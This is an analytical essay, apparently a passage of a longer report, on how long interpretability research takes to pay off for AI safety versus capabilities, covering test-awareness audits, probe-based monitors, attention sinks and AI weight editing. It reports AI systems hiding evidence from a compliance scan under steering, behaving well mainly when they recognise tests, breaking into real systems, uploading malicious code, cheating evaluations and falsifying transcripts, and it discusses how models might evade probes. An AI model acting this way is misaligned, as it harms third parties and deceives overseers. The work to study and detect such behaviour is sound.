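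Such models are extremely expensive to train, and *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* concedes that developers will probably never build their leading models this way. The researchers aim to explain a moderate-sized model completely, perhaps one as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. Gao named an even smaller step, an interpretable version of GPT-1, from 2018. He hoped that studying it would show researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2. Because these steps have to happen one after another, his plan needs a good deal of time.

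One commenter doubted that fully understanding a model is possible, arguing that a model absorbs more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. Even to answer one question with certainty, the commenter argued, researchers would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could invalidate the answer. A supporter of Gao's approach replied that pragmatic methods would stop helping sooner, because developers who use a signal to correct their models also train them to evade it. Full understanding, the supporter argued, might reveal the cause of the fault, which developers could then fix directly. The supporter called an approach promising if it could lead somewhere "given 10 years of effort, plus maybe lots of AI labour".

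### Two years or ten

Gao didn't say how long his approach would take, so the supporter's ten years is the best available figure. The table compares what each agenda might have produced if critical systems arrived two or ten years after December 2025.

| Agenda | Lead time | Critical systems in December 2027 | Critical systems in December 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's scanner | 5 to 10 years from April 2025, with a partial version by 2027 | At best, a check that finds most problems | A scanner that works on very advanced AI, if his forecast is right |
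| DeepMind's pragmatic work | About two weeks for a project to show promise, and up to ten years for the work to pay off | Probes, steering methods and people used to investigating strange behaviour | Better versions of these, but probably no guarantee against deception |
| Ambitious reverse-engineering | Perhaps ten years, possibly with a lot of AI labour | Some fully explained circuits, and perhaps a small model | Perhaps a complete account of a model like GPT-3, and methods that work on stronger ones |

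If powerful AI arrives in 2027, pragmatic work looks clearly best, because its tools suit models like today's and each is useful without the others. Amodei's agenda comes second because even a partial version could still detect some dangerous models.

The comparison between pragmatic and ambitious interpretability is closer if the critical systems are ten years away. Many of today's probes and steering vectors will be useless by then, just as measurements of LSTM gates became useless for transformers. Pragmatic researchers can make new ones for each generation of models, provided that the critical systems still have readable activations and aren't good at evading inspection. If either condition fails, only the more ambitious agendas offer much hope of auditing those systems.

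Full understanding could also produce the largest spillovers. OpenAI's researchers hope that fully explaining a model would help them develop a general theory of cognition, the kind of basic insight that Hobbhahn and Chan wanted people to be most careful about publishing. If critical systems arrive in 2027, such a theory will probably come too late to speed them up. The worst time for ambitious work would be several years later, when developers might know enough to build stronger models but auditors still couldn't recognise a deceptive one.

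## Safety uses of interpretability on current models, 2025 to 2026

AI companies began using interpretability tools on models they were about to release, though these tools were less ambitious than the complete explanations and reliable scanners that researchers were arguing about. These uses are the best available test of the critics' claim that interpretability helps safety only when AI is close to being dangerous.

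Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly towards fully understanding neural networks. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had shifted over the past year towards research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier.

One reason Lindsey gives is that a model's written reasoning may reveal less of how it solves a problem. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

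Lindsey's other reasons are that someone has to investigate incidents in which AI systems have attacked real computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that developers need to predict how training will change a model. All of these needs concern existing models. But a team has an incentive to believe its own work is useful, so individual cases are better evidence than the announcement.

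### Does a model behave well only in tests?

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was the first Claude model whose safety evaluation used mechanistic interpretability. As training progressed, the model remarked more often that test scenarios looked artificial. Models rarely misbehave after saying this, so its good results might have depended partly on recognising the tests. Researchers could discard the runs in which it mentioned a test, but they would miss any in which it recognised one without saying so.

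According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model, the researchers first looked for internal changes by training a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and comparing an early version of the model with the final one. On one set of test prompts, made up of honeypots (invented situations that tempt a model to do something wrong), the feature that strengthened most represented fake or suspicious content. The researchers measured it on the prompts alone, so the model's own remarks about tests could not explain the increase.

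They then steered the model away from 14 directions that seemed related to recognising a test. Ten were autoencoder features, and the other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The table gives the results for the final model.

| Test | Responses that mentioned a test, without steering | Misaligned actions, without steering | Misaligned actions, with the most harmful steering |
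|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Steering along ten random features at the same strength produced no misaligned actions on the honeypots, so the increase cannot be explained by the size of the disturbance alone.

In one honeypot, a compliance scan was about to expose the model's part in sharing proprietary company techniques with students, and the model could delete the evidence first. Without steering, it refused to do so and did not mention a test. When the researchers steered it away from the idea of being tested, it deleted the files. The original response alone gave no reason to suspect that the refusal depended on recognising a test.

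The older Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in about 11% of the honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 seemed to be 11 percentage points better, but in the worst case steering removed eight or nine points of that improvement, so it could have depended largely on the model recognising the honeypots. On research sabotage, Sonnet 4 had misbehaved more than 40% of the time, and steering removed only a few points of Sonnet 4.5's improvement, so most of that improvement looks genuine.

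These figures are rough because steering can also damage a model's reasoning, and a direction meant to represent tests might partly represent ethics. The researchers also checked how well four of the features predicted behaviour without steering, using 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features distinguished good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance. The researchers found no features representing deception or secrecy among those that had changed during training, but warned that this didn't rule out deception.

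Anthropic released the model under its ASL-3 safeguards, which it chose based on tests for dangerous capabilities rather than the interpretability results. Those results were somewhat reassuring, because steering never made the final model more misaligned than its predecessors, but they also gave Anthropic a reason to build more realistic tests. They helped Anthropic better estimate how far to trust the other evidence. This is useful to a developer deciding on a release, but it reduces risk only if the developer acts on it.

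### From a first attempt to a routine check

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. Steering the model away from recognising tests again increased misaligned behaviour, mostly by making it more willing to assist with misuse and follow harmful operator instructions. The blog post *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky’s Case* complains that the company published this and other worrying results and "shipped anyway".

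The complaint is reasonable if no result could have stopped the release. But releasing the model doesn't show that the experiment was pointless, since a small enough effect is a good reason to release it. To judge whether the result could have changed the decision, outsiders would need to know in advance how large an effect would have led to a delay.

In April 2026, the same kinds of tools played a larger role in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the card, reports that activations indicated a suspicion of being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Anthropic also used autoencoder features to choose training transcripts for review. According to *Section 4b*, another part of the notes, these features represented concepts such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating instead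 of doing the task). Nine days later, the card for Claude Opus 4.7 described the methods as established practice.

This kind of audit had therefore gone from its first use to a routine check in about seven months. Reviewing training this way may also be more useful than a late audit, because developers can still change the training before they have a finished model to sell.

### Turning activations into sentences

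An autoencoder feature is only as informative as its label. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted descriptions that could express more than one concept. Their method, the natural language autoencoder, uses two copies of the language model under study. The first turns an activation vector into a short written description, and the second predicts the vector from that description alone. The researchers train both copies together to make the predicted vector as close as possible to the original.

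Suppose a vector carries the information that a conversation looks like a staged test about shutting down an AI. If the first copy writes only "a conversation about computers", the second copy has too little information to rebuild the vector well. A description that mentions the staged test allows a better reconstruction. Training thus rewards informative descriptions, but it does not directly reward truthful ones, so the first copy could add false details that do little harm to the reconstruction. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with other methods.

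Researchers used the tool to audit Opus 4.6 before its release, and it revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. They also tried it on a model that other researchers had deliberately made misaligned. AI agents investigating this model did better with the tool than without it, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. An auditor can't train an ordinary probe to find an unknown goal, but the tool's plain-language descriptions might suggest what to look for.

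The clearest report of interpretability changing a product is a news article, Bleeding Edge AI's *Anthropic Read Claude's Mind to Fix a Production Bug* (2026). It credits an interpretability tool with helping Anthropic diagnose a fault in Claude's language output and fix it in Opus 4.6. This is good evidence that interpretability can now find the cause of strange behaviour, but weak evidence that it has reduced the risk of catastrophe, because a team that cared only about selling a better product would have wanted the same fix.

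### J-space and reasoning that nobody wrote down

Lindsey's concern about unwritten reasoning also explains the interest in a discovery Anthropic announced in July 2026. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues that part of a model's activity works like a shared workspace for ideas. According to Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026), Claude uses this small workspace, now called J-space, to hold and manipulate ideas without putting them into words.

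The researchers read it with a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table showing how much a small change in each number of one list would change each number of another. For example, if adding 0.01 to one entry of a vector raises the model's score for the word "spider" by 0.03, the matching entry in the table is 3. The J-lens averages such tables over many positions in many texts to get one fixed table for each layer. Researchers can then apply the table to a new activation vector to see which words that vector makes more likely.

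Suppose someone asks a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model can answer "eight" without writing "spider", but a successful reading from a middle layer would show that word. An overseer could then see an intermediate step that the output left out.

Some positions in the average give very noisy readings. In October, Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey described an improved version for Anthropic. It groups similar activations, computes a table for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. This version was more reliable than the original at finding intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

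This is a plausible basis for a monitor, but finding "spider" is much easier than finding a plan that a model has learned to conceal. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, notes that Anthropic had already traced hidden multi-step reasoning in an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The new work makes such reasoning easier to read. Tests with misaligned models will be needed to show how well it works as a safeguard.

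### Investigating real incidents

By the summer of 2026, researchers could study real incidents as well as scenarios invented to tempt models into misbehaving. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, according to Stan's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026).

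Anthropic found the incidents by searching text, without needing to look inside a model. It first examined about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a group of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found all four incidents and nothing else as serious.

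Interpretability could help more in explaining why the models acted as they did, for instance whether a model mistook a real company for part of the simulation or recognised that the victim was real and continued. Lindsey says that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that his team put a lot of work into this investigation and a later one.

The later investigation examined tests in which AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because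 they were aware of being tested. Researchers had tried to separate the same two explanations in the Sonnet 4.5 audit a year earlier, so even a routine method had not produced an answer that both organisations accepted.

It is also hard to credit interpretability with the first corrective measures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced changes on August 31, before the company published either assessment. It blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models that Anthropic had described in earlier system cards: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The investigators may have had early results by August, but the company evidently acted before it had a full account of the models' internals.

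OpenAI's most serious incident of the year is stronger evidence that interpretability had not become indispensable. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. Henry notes that investigators from the evaluation group METR and from Redwood Research relied on about 1,300 transcripts and a message board the agents had used (*Unread, Not Unreadable*, 2026). He searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report and found no mention of activations or interpretability.

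A simpler safeguard might have been enough. OpenAI said that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the system wasn't running at the time. But METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it could not rule out better forgeries. Such tampering is one of the best arguments for a second source of evidence inside the model.

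The investigators also had no way to use such a tool. OpenAI told METR that the main model involved was no longer available, even to its own researchers. Recording a model's activations requires running it, so no tool would have helped unless someone had saved the activations earlier. Henry adds that the tools were immature, since DeepMind's team had found in December 2025 that most of them worked poorly on agents and long chains of reasoning. The safety benefit can therefore be delayed even after researchers finish the science, because a developer hasn't kept the model or installed the tool.

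### Monitors that only have to be good enough

OpenAI was using interpretability in its own monitoring by October. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a multi-stage system that starts with probes on a model's activations. AI reviewers and investigators handle the next stages, and people respond to serious cases.

A probe suits the first layer because it takes little compute to run and the first layer doesn't have to make the final decision. If the probe flags 1% of a million actions, the reviewer that uses more compute has to examine only 10,000 of them. The probe will raise many false alarms, which matters little if the later layers can dismiss them, but it must not miss too many dangerous actions. Nanda argued for this kind of combination in 2025.

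Researchers are also making probes for new kinds of misbehaviour. In September, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reported a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and introduced probes that detect it in real time. The paper opens with the Hugging Face incident, because the agents had been trying to find out how to cheat on an evaluation without getting caught. It came out about two months after the break-in, so a new monitor evidently doesn't take years to build once people know what to look for and have models that do it.

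### How long the research took

The methods are older than these uses. Anthropic described superposition in small artificial networks in September 2022. In October 2023, it published its first detailed results with sparse autoencoders on a language model, which had a single layer. The table below gives the approximate time between several steps and the safety uses that followed.

| Safety use | Research it drew on | Lag |
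|---|---|---|
| Features in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, September 2025 | Theory of superposition, September 2022 | 3 years |
| The same features | Autoencoder on a one-layer language model, October 2023 | Almost 2 years |
| Steering in the Sonnet 4.5 audit | Activation addition, an early form of steering, May 2023 | Over 2 years |
| Written descriptions in the Opus 4.6 audit, by February 2026 | Language models that describe activations in words, early 2024 | About 2 years |
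| Probes in OpenAI's monitoring, by October 2026 | Linear probes, 2016 | About 10 years |

Some of these lags greatly overstate the lead time. Building a monitor out of linear probes did not require ten years of successive steps. For most of that time, developers had no agents that could break into other companies' computers, so they had little reason to monitor for break-ins. Scale was also a smaller obstacle than the dates suggest. In April 2024, researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread were still studying autoencoders on a four-layer network. A month later, the company published millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet.

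More recent methods have also been used in audits sooner. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of Anthropic's interpretability publications, has a December 2025 entry for a method that gets language models to answer questions about their own activations. A related method by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues contributed to an audit by February 2026, three months before they published the method. But a team that reuses existing models, software and expertise benefits from the years of work that produced them, so a short final step doesn't mean the whole process could have been short.

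It is harder to say how much of the earlier work each use needed. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, researchers found one of the most effective directions in longer conversations by subtracting activations for a "real" prompt from activations for a "fictional" one. This required neither a theory of superposition nor an autoencoder, and researchers could have done it in 2023. The autoencoder contributed a list of what had changed during training, which someone could examine without knowing in advance what to look for. In this case, the model's remarks about tests had already given researchers an idea of what to look for, and the list mainly confirmed and refined it.

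The audit relied even less on the work on circuits. Anthropic admitted that it didn't understand how recognising a test changed the model's behaviour, and suggested that methods for finding circuits might explain it later. Olah and others had begun publishing their work on circuits in image models in 2020, but five years later this line of research, one of the field's most ambitious, was still not part of the audit. Measuring lead times only for methods that found a use leaves out such cases, so the typical lead time looks too short.

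Safety payoffs did not obviously come later than capability spillovers. Autoencoders took 23 months to go from a one-layer model to a release audit. Induction heads took about two years to go from Anthropic's first report to a commercial language model with a related design. In these cases, engineers with a clear score to improve did not apply the research much sooner than safety researchers with an immediate problem. But each is a single example, and the commercial model was a finished product, while the audit only informed a judgement.

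### Early payoffs or late ones?

The critics may have been wrong. Anthropic judged Sonnet 4.5 to be well below its thresholds for the next, stricter level of safeguards, so by the company's own assessment, the first audit of this kind was done on a model that was not close to critical. Since then, people have used interpretability to question test results, review training, diagnose faults and monitor agents. If critical systems are still ten years away, researchers will have had a long time to practise on models whose mistakes are survivable.

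Someone who thinks the models of 2026 are nearly critical would interpret the same facts differently. Hundreds of agents joined an attack on another company, and Mythos 5 affected real people in a fifth of AISI's runs. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but unauthorised action by a more capable system might be catastrophic. On this view, the benefits of interpretability have arrived roughly when the critics predicted, with AI already becoming dangerous.

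This view has some merit even if critical systems are further away, because some tools become more necessary as models become more capable. For example, there is no need to audit whether a model behaves well only in tests if it can't recognise a test. Interpretability paid off without critical systems, but only once models were capable enough to cause the problem.

The second reading also makes the early start look more valuable. Suppose critical systems arrive in September 2027, and researchers had put off the work on superposition until the first audit became necessary, in September 2025. With the same three-year lag, autoencoder features would have arrived in September 2028, a year too late. Steering, with its two-year lag, would have been ready in September 2027, just in time but with no opportunity to practise. If critical systems arrive in 2035, a three-year delay would have left plenty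 of time for both.

Neither reading bears much on the reliable audit that Bushnaq and Amodei had in mind. In a November 2026 survey announced by the University of Oxford, Fazl Barez, Tung-Yu Wu and their collaborators stress that understanding a model does not by itself make it safe. They propose judging an explanation by its accuracy, completeness, consistency, testability and clarity. The uses of 2025 and 2026 have needed only some of these qualities. An incomplete explanation was enough to show that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but it would not be enough to show that a model has no hidden goal. The critics' claim about timing is therefore wrong for tools that add to other evidence, but it is still untested for tools that would have to provide conclusive evidence.

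## Capability uses of interpretability up to 2026

The critics also claim that spillovers arrive almost at once. Induction heads fit this only partly, since a prototype appeared after nine months and a commercial model after about two years. Research on attention sinks is another test of the claim, and most of the steps in it have clear dates.

### What an attention sink is

An attention head gets its weights from relevance scores, x₁ to x_N, for the earlier tokens. A function called softmax converts them:

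weight of token i = e^(x_i) / [e^(x₁) + … + e^(x_N)]

These weights always add up to one, even when no token is relevant. If three tokens all score −3, each gets a weight of one third, and the head copies a mixture of useless information. Trained models mostly avoid this by putting the spare weight on the first few tokens of the text, whatever those tokens are. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named these tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, and suggested that the first tokens acquire this role because all later tokens can attend to them.

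The researchers were trying to run chatbots through very long conversations. A model stores intermediate results for every token it has processed, so its memory use keeps growing. Keeping only the most recent results saved memory but ruined the model's predictions. With only the last 1,024 tokens in memory, Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a perplexity of 5,158.

To find out why, they plotted the attention weights of a smaller Llama 2 model. Heads throughout the model, except in the bottom two layers, put heavy weight on the first token. Deleting its stored results therefore removed a large part of the sum in the softmax and distorted all the other weights. When the researchers kept the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020, perplexity fell to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60, so the tokens' position mattered, not their meaning.

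The resulting method, StreamingLLM, worked on existing models without further training. It kept them stable across 4 million tokens and ran up to 22.2 times as fast as the only workable alternative, which recalculated everything in the window for each new token. But the models could still use only the text they had kept, so they couldn't use any more of a long conversation than before.

### Interpretability or ordinary engineering?

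Xiao and colleagues recorded what happened inside a model, formed a hypothesis and tested it by changing the input. This is interpretability in the broad sense Potts uses, but they wanted to make models run better and didn't reverse-engineer the mechanism in any detail.

Interpretability researchers had already seen something similar in 2019, when Kevin Clark and colleagues found that many heads in BERT, an earlier language model from Google, put most of their attention on a separator token. They suggested that a head does this when it has nothing useful to contribute. Xiao and colleagues also mention a precedent from quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Engineers working on it had run into the same behaviour because it produces extreme values that are hard to compress. So interpretability researchers saw the pattern first, but engineers may well have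 found it without them.

Detailed explanations of attention sinks came after engineers had already been using them for over two years. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traced the sink in that model to three interacting components. Disrupting any one of them weakened, removed or moved the sink, but other models have sinks without having all three. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey from the same month, still describes several explanations, including limits of softmax and circuits that produce extreme values. As with induction heads, engineers didn't have to wait for a full explanation, so the most ambitious kind of interpretability research contributed little to this spillover.

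### From a shortcut to new models

StreamingLLM was usable as soon as the paper came out, and by early 2024 Nvidia had added it to its software for running language models. Changes to the models took longer. In July 2023, the programmer Evan Miller had proposed adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax formula, so the weights no longer have to total 1. In the earlier example, three tokens that each score −3 would then get about 4% each, and the head would copy very little. Xiao and colleagues tried this on a small model, but got better results by adding a special token at the start of every training text to serve as the sink.

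*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (May 2025) took another approach, adding gates that can reduce a head's output to almost nothing, so that spare attention weight no longer has to go to a sink. This removed the sinks from models with 1 billion and 15 billion parameters, and may also make the models easier to extend to longer texts. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) confirms that observations of sinks motivated designs like this.

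Companies soon released models with such changes. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, from August 2025, replace Miller's 1 with a number that each head learns during training. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released a month later, uses gated attention. Both came out about two years after Xiao's paper, about the same lag as for induction heads. Alibaba released Qwen3-Next only about four months after the gating method was published, but its own researchers had developed the method.

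The record therefore supports a narrower version of the critics' claim. A spillover can take effect immediately if it changes only how people run an existing model. If it requires a new model, someone has to test the design at a larger scale and then wait for the next training run. The safety uses of 2025 and 2026 had similar lags of about two to three years.

Attention sinks also have a safety use. *Surgery* (February 2026) uses them to protect a model against further training that would make it harmful. It appeared 29 months after StreamingLLM, so the capability use came first. But attackers can also use attention sinks to make backdoors more effective, according to the same paper.

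Interpretability research on sinks has since produced a training method too. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) studied the unusually large activations that often accompany sinks and used the findings to improve Qwen3 models. After fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), its method consistently beat gated attention on five tests of knowledge and reasoning. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because developers normally build gates into a model from the start.

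### Interpretability in the training process

Other researchers use interpretability tools directly in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. This is difficult when scoring the answers takes a lot of time or money. In February 2026, Goodfire published a method that takes the score from the model's own features. The researchers trained probes to detect claims that were probably false and rewarded the model for correcting them. The resulting version of Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was 58% less likely to state falsehoods than the original.

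A more truthful model is safer and easier to sell. The method could also reduce the compute needed for reinforcement learning, because a probe uses far less than a second language model that checks each answer. But if the model learned to evade the probe, as Hobbhahn and Chan had warned, a company would have a better product but could no longer rely on the probe to monitor it.

Goodfire has also worked on data for preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. According to Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models and training data, Goodfire predicted how this training would change a model's behaviour, traced unwanted changes to individual examples, and tested fixes that kept the wider capability gains.

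Even a fix made purely for safety can save development time. Goodfire cites an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI missed the problem in its tests before release and withdrew the update after users complained. A tool that caught such faults during training would protect users and spare the developer a failed release.

### An AI that edited another AI's weights

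In November 2026, a much larger gain seemed to have come from looking inside a model. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at mathematics without ordinary training. Astra changed 0.016% of Qwen's weights. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reports the results, including those on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

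| Measure | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, correct answers | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), correct answers | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions), accuracy | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that reached the length limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The last row explains most of the others. The original model usually repeated itself until it ran out of space, without reaching an answer. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reports that when the model repeats itself, its activations shift in a consistent direction. Astra edited two layers to push the activations the other way.

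Astra's change to Qwen's weights involved interpretability, because it is close to steering, except that the correction is stored in the weights. Barry found that an ordinary steering vector does the same job. He could also choose the weights with a standard optimisation method in a couple of runs of about a minute each, changing an eighth as many weights as Astra had. Astra's best attempt took 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours of waiting during an outage, and involved 80 runs of Python code. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that the announcement did not clearly separate this experiment from others in which Astra did read raw weights without running code. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, thinks a capable human researcher could have done all of it.

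The sixfold gain is weak evidence of how far such edits could speed up AI. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the original model scores 44–52% when users turn off its long-form reasoning, which is on by default. On Qwen, the edits removed an obstacle to an ability the model already had. On a small Gemma model that rarely gets stuck, Astra's edits raised the MATH-500 score only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Steering was also more than three years old by then, so the gain was hardly an immediate spillover from interpretability research.

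The head of Pause AI, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced models, warned that successful weight editing could speed up dangerous progress. The concern would be greater if the method added abilities to a leading model, which these experiments did not attempt.

### Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI

An interpretability finding made inside a leading developer can affect the company's next training run, while a published one can take months to reach it. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, including Goodfire, would work with the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models with the main objective of "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The main audience is OpenAI's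 researchers, who will use the findings to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish what it learns as the work progresses.

Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, though he welcomes the extra help with interpretability. METR has a clearer oversight role. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within agreed limits. Goodfire describes its general goal as making AI that can be "understood, debugged, and shaped like software", and a company that can debug its models more easily can probably improve them faster. OpenAI intends to use the findings for safety, but the quoted terms would not stop its researchers from applying what they learn about a faulty training run to the next one.

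OpenAI's interest was at least partly about safety. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer while staff were trying to understand how the company's models had caused security breaches. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down. By early December, the agreement was too recent to show whether it would do more for safety or capabilities.

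### How much time an efficiency gain is worth

To compare spillovers with the speedups in earlier arguments, we can convert gains in efficiency into calendar time. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, which means developers can reach the same capability with a sixth of the compute. If a finding multiplies efficiency by g, it is worth the time that ordinary progress would take to do the same:

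time in years = ln g / ln 6

For a 10% gain, g is 1.1 and the result is 0.053 years, or about 19 days.

| Efficiency gain | Equivalent time | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 1 week | A paper that brings AGI forward by one week |
| 10% | 19 days | |
| 25% | 45 days | Hyena's saving of 20% in training compute, had it applied to leading models |
| Twofold | 4.6 months | |
| 2.4-fold | 6 months | The speedup in 1a3orn's trade |
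| 36-fold | 2 years | The speedup in Soares's model |

Soares's two years would take about 38 separate gains of 10%, and interpretability has produced nothing close to that in the public record. StreamingLLM's 22-fold speedup applies to one way of running models on very long texts, not to the cost of reaching a given capability, so it doesn't count as a 22-fold gain.

The times in the table are upper limits if others would soon have found the same thing. Suppose a team publishes a 10% efficiency gain today that another laboratory would have published in three months. If critical systems would otherwise arrive within those three months, publication could bring them forward by up to 19 days. If they are three years away, the algorithm would have been available for nearly all of that time anyway, so the only lasting effect is the extra research done in the first three months. Even if the gain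 made all research 10% faster, this effect would be about nine days.

The sixfold rate already includes findings like this one. If engineers spend a month adopting this one instead of another improvement of the same size, overall progress is no faster. Developers also get more compute every year, in addition to better algorithms. If compute grew threefold a year, the two together would give 18-fold growth, and a 10% gain would be worth only 12 days of progress.

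An interpretability team that tests only small models can badly underestimate its own spillovers, because many improvements are worth more in larger training runs, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In his invented example, a new design is 1.1 times as efficient as the old one in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run with 100,000 times as much compute. The estimate would be 19 days of progress based on the small run and about nine months based on the large one.

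### Leaked insights when algorithms drive progress

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that most of the recent growth in capabilities has come from algorithmic progress. His position lets him see results that outsiders can't. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

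This makes leaks more damaging, because a rival can use a copied idea on the chips it already has, whereas it can't copy a data centre. At the sixfold rate, a rival a year behind in algorithms would catch up if it obtained everything the leader knew, and a single insight worth a 10% gain would save it 19 days. Companies evidently take this risk seriously. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

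A leak of something the leading developer already uses helps its rivals catch up, but it doesn't directly bring the first critical system closer. Insights from outside the leading companies can bring it closer, because they are new to the leader too. Kaplan's statement also covers every kind of algorithm, so we can't tell from it how much interpretability contributed. Because companies keep their best methods secret, the published examples probably undercount the capability uses of interpretability.

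The harm from a spillover also depends on what developers have agreed to. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories commit to common limits and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. The limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. If developers kept to such limits, an efficiency gain would bring them to the next limit sooner, but they would have to wait there until they reached the milestone. Interpretability could shorten the wait by helping them reach it.

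Kaplan supports shared measures but warns that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. Radar Digital gives an example from his data, in which three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. A method like Goodfire's, which derives rewards from a model's features, could therefore make a model more capable without bringing it closer to a limit based on loss alone.

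## Whether AI researchers can shorten the years interpretability needs

Research on sparse autoencoders took almost two years to get from a one-layer language model to a release audit, and people did most of the work. People who argue for starting early assume that later researchers couldn't go much faster, because each step has to wait for the one before it. But AI systems now write code, run experiments and analyse results, which is much of what interpretability researchers do. If AI can get through all the steps in a few months, there is little reason to start years ahead.

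### Using one model to explain another

Olah has said that interpretability may need AI automation, since a large model has far more parts than people could examine one by one. In 2023, OpenAI tried this on GPT-2. For each neuron, GPT-4 read passages that activated it and wrote a short description of what the neuron seemed to respond to. The researchers then tested whether a model could predict the neuron's activations from the description alone. Nick Cammarata, who started the project, wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

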